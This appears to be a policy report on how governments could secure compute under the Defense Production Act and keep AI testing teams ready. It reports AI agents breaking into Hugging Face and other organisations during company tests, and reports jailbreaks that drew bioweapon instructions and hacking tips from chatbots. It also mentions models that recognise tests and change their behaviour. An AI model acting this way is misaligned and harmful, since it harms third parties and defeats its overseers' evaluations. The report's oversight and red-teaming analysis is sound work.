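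Title I also has a scarcity test, which requires the President to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition for using Title I in general, but the statute's wording applies it when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. On that reading, the government would not need the finding to rent some processors under a rated order, but would need it to ration processors across the economy.

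### A power that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers are due to expire on December 11, 2026. They had already lapsed on September 30, 2025. After Congress revived them, a defense law moved their expiry from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) then moved it to December 11. The President signed that law on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

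Agencies have made plans despite the short extensions. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on December 4, sets procedures for rated orders for energy. Priority for electricity could matter as much to a data center as priority for processors. But the rule appeared one week before the powers it relies on were due to end.

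During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an existing one, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They can arguably still place rated orders under an umbrella contract that had a rating before the lapse. As a cheap precaution, the government could sign rated umbrella contracts with several cloud companies and AI developers while the Act is in force, and order nothing until it needs to. The contracts would also settle prices, security rules and technical details in advance.

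A pending House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but might make it harder to use for AI. It would allow priority orders only during a national emergency declared by the President, a declared natural disaster, or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, and it had no Senate counterpart as of mid-August.

Under those terms, the President would probably have to declare a national emergency before the government could use priority orders to investigate an AI incident. Testing models before anything had gone wrong would be hard to fit under any of the three conditions, so a government that wanted compute for that would need its own machines or a paid contract.

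### Production or priority

A missile line may close without government orders, but the large cloud companies are unlikely to shut down while AI companies keep buying computing power, so the government does not have to buy it to keep them at a minimum sustaining rate. The closest earlier case is seasonal flu vaccine, whose yearly sales keep a plant ready for a pandemic. Computing power needs even less adaptation, because the same processor can serve a commercial customer in the morning and a government tester in the afternoon.

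Paying for production capacity would make more sense in a crisis that reduced the supply of compute, such as attacks on several data centers or a halt in chip imports. A priority order could then only move the shortage from the government to another customer, possibly a hospital or a bank. Spare processors in different places would be more useful in such a crisis than priority access.

In a large cyberattack, banks and power companies would want compute for their own defense at the same time as the government, much as several missile programs needed rocket motors at once in 2022. Priority would still help the government, but officials would need to decide beforehand which private users they were willing to displace.

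Britain has a further reason to own machines. If a British agency rents processors in the United States, it could have to wait behind a US agency that can issue American priority orders, which the British government cannot. Germany insisted on domestic vaccine production because of a similar worry about export bans.

We think the best combination for the United States is an emergency rule for research machines, rated umbrella contracts with cloud companies and developers, and a small secure cluster in regular use. A larger standby contract would be worth adding if companies offered it for about a tenth of the normal rent. Keeping 10,000 processors idle seems hard to justify.

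The government should also practice taking over rented processors. At $4 per processor-hour, taking over 1,000 for a day would cost $96,000. By doing this once a year with a real model and a real deadline, a team would learn whether its software ran, whether its security approvals were in order and how long the company took to clear the machines.

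## Government teams that test AI models: keeping people, tools and access ready

Processors are of little use in an AI emergency without people who know what to run on them. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behavior before its release, called pre-deployment evaluation, depends mainly on a small group of specialists and on the developer's willingness to hand over the model. Britain and the United States each pay for a standing team to do this work. But in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the outside investigators who went to OpenAI's offices came from two nonprofit research groups.

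### What a test needs

Part of the testers' work is trying to make a model do things it should refuse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes how four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute got a chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon after a program had sent it thousands of prompts. The institute's testers also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, which took them about six hours.

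Experts then have to judge the answers, such as a biologist who can say whether a recipe would work or a security specialist who can say whether an attack is real. IFP, a Washington think tank that estimated what the US testing center needs, points out that testers must also experiment to find the setup in which a model performs best. Testers read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check how it reached a solution, or whether it failed only because the question was faulty.

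Some of this work involves secret information about weapons, so some testers need security clearances and secure rooms. The US center leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A June 2026 executive order created a separate, classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains.

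Test software is easier to obtain. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its program for running tests, along with several related tools. Governments, companies and academics around the world use them, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

Access to the model is harder to secure in advance. Testers often want a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so they can measure what the model can do as well as how well it refuses. Developers have frequently given the US center such versions, Executive Gov reports, but they do so under voluntary agreements. The June order likewise asks participating developers for certain models up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The US center is also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on privacy-preserving test methods (Collins, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods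 for AI Evaluations*). These might persuade a developer to allow tests it would otherwise refuse.

### The British and American teams

Britain created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

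The American team began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and foreign models. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

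| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in mid-2026 | About 100 | Probably about 30 |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Tests completed | Over 30 models by December 2025 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| More money | £120 million announced in October 2026 | $27 million requested for fiscal year 2027 |

Two of these figures are estimates from published comparisons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center's regular $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the extra £120 million but not the number of years it covers.

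The two teams' totals are not directly comparable, although they make it seem that the American team ran more tests with far less money. One total counts models and the other counts evaluations, and the UK institute also pays for research and grants. Transformer offers a better comparison, based on the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish about each new model. Those for three recent models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center.

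The US center has also lost leaders quickly. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on July 20 after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), but a Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary. By November the center still had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Other staff have left, but there seems to be no public count.

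In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. A senator asked the White House about reports of the halt that month (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). The halt was not complete, since NIST's list of the center's publications includes a later item on a Chinese model released in August, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027.

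The UK institute's leadership has also changed, with an interim director in May and two directors by the end of November, but it kept publishing. In April it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, which a team hired after the announcement could not have done. Ministers used the findings almost at once in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter dated April 15 warning businesses that the threat was changing. The letter cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models, according to the law firm Wiggin.

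### The investigation of July's break-in

The July incident created a different kind of demand. The harm occurred during OpenAI's own tests, so a government evaluation shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it. But investigators needed similar skills afterward, because they had to read many transcripts and work out why the agents had behaved as they did.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the independent investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they started a week before OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference in early August.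 They therefore began about two weeks after July 13, the last day they examined, and published roughly four weeks after starting.

OpenAI gave the team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered its questions and let it use OpenAI's models enough to analyze the transcripts quickly. OpenAI did not pay the team. The work was limited to seven agreed questions, mostly about a single week. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned remedies.

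OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. OpenAI published its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had not seen that report beforehand and did not check its claims.

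According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would need to include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. The July team had some of this access, and OpenAI decided how much.

The surge response was fast but small. METR and Redwood already employed people who study how AI agents behave, so they didn't have to recruit or train anyone. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had hacked other organizations during tests (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). If all three companies had wanted investigations this deep at the same time, the same three people could not have done them all on that schedule.

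It is unclear what governments contributed. None of the three investigators worked for a government, and neither testing body seems to have published an investigation. The US center lost its director a week after the events under study, and its planning for such incidents was at an early stage. Two months earlier, *AI Incident Management*, a presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026), one of whom worked at the center, was subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space." The center later issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, which may help with the next one.

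### An invented example: how many tests keep a team in practice

Suppose a government has a team of 40 testers. Each test takes eight people four weeks, and everyone works 46 weeks a year. (These figures are invented.) The team can run five tests at a time, and each group of eight can finish 11.5 a year:

**maximum tests a year = (40 / 8) × (46 / 4) = 57.5, or about 57**

Suppose also that each person needs to work on four tests a year to stay practiced:

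**minimum tests a year = (40 × 4) / 8 = 20**

This minimum resembles a missile line's minimum sustaining rate, but it is based only on keeping the team's skills current. The team has no break-even point because the government pays the salaries whether or not there are any tests. At IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a year for each technical expert, including overhead, the 40 people cost $14 million a year. Each test therefore costs about $250,000 if the team runs the maximum number and $700,000 if it runs the minimum.

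The gap of 37 tests between the two rates overstates how much the team could do in a crisis. In a normal year, staff would spend much of that time writing new tests, which they can't postpone indefinitely. The yearly total also doesn't reflect the limit of five tests at a time. If seven developers each had an urgent problem in the same month, two would have to wait.

Needing rare specialists can lower the maximum considerably. If every test needs one of two biologists with a security clearance, the team can run only 23 tests a year. If one of them leaves, the team can run only 11, and the other testers no longer get the 20 they need for practice. The government would still be paying 39 people, most of whom would have too little work.

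Tests may also take longer as models improve. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." If a test took six weeks instead of four, the maximum would fall from 57 to 38. A bigger computing budget could shorten some tests, but not the time people need to interpret the results.

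Finally, the calculation works only if there are enough models to test. Under its rule, the UK institute's 100 people would need 50 tests a year, but the institute tested about 15 models a year in its first two years. This gap does not show that its staff are out of practice, because several groups can test the same model for different dangers and many of the staff do research. But a few developers decide how many unreleased models a government can see, so the government cannot always arrange more practice when its testers need it.

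### Why stored tests are not enough

Something like a smart shutdown would work worse for AI testing than it does for weapons. A government could try to save money by storing its test software and records and hiring testers when it needed them, but a test from two years ago may be of little use on a new model, even if the people who wrote it come back. The Army, by contrast, still wanted much the same Stinger after most of the workers who could assemble it had retired.

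The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, a pace that would raise it eightfold in two years. A hard test becomes one that every model passes, and is then little help in identifying which models are dangerous. The institute is also studying whether models recognize tests and change their behavior, which could make old and widely known tests particularly unreliable.

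IFP is more optimistic and assumes that a test, once built, can run for many years before it needs major updates. This may be true of the software that runs the tests and records the answers. It seems less likely to be true of the tasks, at least in hacking, where models have recently completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. A team that reassembles in an emergency might not learn that a task has become too easy until it gets a misleading result, while a team that tests every important new model would already know.

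Regular testing is more like making seasonal flu vaccine than keeping spare machines, because the work is useful in itself. Developers repair the faults that testers find. Beaumont reports that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in the companies' protections against biological misuse. So only part of a testing team's budget is a holding cost.

### Permanent staff, reserves, retainers and drills

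Suppose the government in the example wants 20 more testers in a crisis. The costs below use IFP's figure for each expert, and the other assumptions are invented.

| Option | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 20 more experts all year | $7.0 million |
| Reserve list | 20 outside experts, each paid for two weeks of practice | $0.3 million |
| Retainer | A private evaluator keeps 20 people available for 10 percent of their full cost | $0.7 million |
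| Drill | The existing 40 people practice for one week | $0.3 million |

A reserve list looks cheap, but the experts on it may be unavailable when the government calls. Many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies, which would need them during a serious incident and might be under investigation. Others work for evaluators such as METR, which could also be busy. The government would have to settle clearances and conflicts of interest beforehand, and some experts would be eligible to work on one company's case but not another's.

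Experts in other parts of government have fewer conflicts of interest. The US center runs a taskforce with members from the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The center can also borrow staff from other agencies, but IFP considers this a stopgap that would not be enough even for a limited version of the center.

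Retainers avoid the recruiting problem because the evaluator keeps its people in practice on other work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for the classified tests, with the Defense Department using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers.

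A retainer could also have improved the terms of the July investigation. The government could pay METR or a similar group to be ready within a few days, and require that officials see the full findings even if the public does not. But the evaluator would still need the developer to give it access, so a retainer is much more useful if the government's agreements with developers already cover investigations after an incident as well as tests before a release.

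Drills can reveal that a clearance has expired or that nobody at the developer has authority to release transcripts, though they do not add testers. The UK institute ran several exercises with national security agencies and other departments in 2025. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA held its first tabletop exercise on a simulated attack involving AI, a four-hour session with companies, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. A more demanding drill would give the team an unfamiliar model on Monday and ask for a usable answer by Friday.

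The most sensible approach is probably a permanent team large enough to test each important model, with a retainer for extra people and a yearly drill that includes them. In the invented figures, the retainer and drill add about $1 million to the team's $14 million cost. A reserve list is also useful for rare subjects, where one extra biologist could help more than ten programmers.

### The case against a standing team

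The team costs far less than a shell plant, but critics can still question its value. IFP estimates that the US center needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its work and $84 million for all of it. Assuming a 10 percent yearly chance of a serious AI incident, the larger budget would have to prevent at least $840 million in losses per incident to be justified as insurance. That threshold is lower if the team's ordinary tests are also valuable.

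Pay is a more persistent problem. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the UK institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many have given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. IFP's estimate uses a US salary of $195,200. No plausible government pay scale will match what the companies pay, so the teams rely on people who want to spend a few years in public service. If the average stay in the invented team is two years, the government has to replace 20 of the 40 testers every year, and the newcomers need tests to learn on.

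The most serious weakness is that testers depend on developers' cooperation. The UK institute has no regulatory power and doesn't receive information about how leading models are trained. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Even if the institute gets later models, companies can still withhold others, perhaps when they have most to hide. Testers don't need permission to test open-weight models, and the US center has assessed several Chinese ones.

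Accurate tests also have little effect if nobody acts on them. The US center seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Trump administration blocked them. Transformer concluded that the center's work had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders.

METR and Redwood could investigate in July only because OpenAI invited them, and neither has a duty to respond next time. Critics could add that their investigation cost taxpayers nothing, but a public team can receive secret intelligence and brief ministers within days, as the UK institute did in April. That is a good reason to keep a public team, and the case is much stronger if the law guarantees the team access.

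Congress has moved slowly on the center's legal status. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the center into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft bill would authorize $100 million and require leading developers to have a licensed auditor, but would not make them follow the auditor's recommendations.
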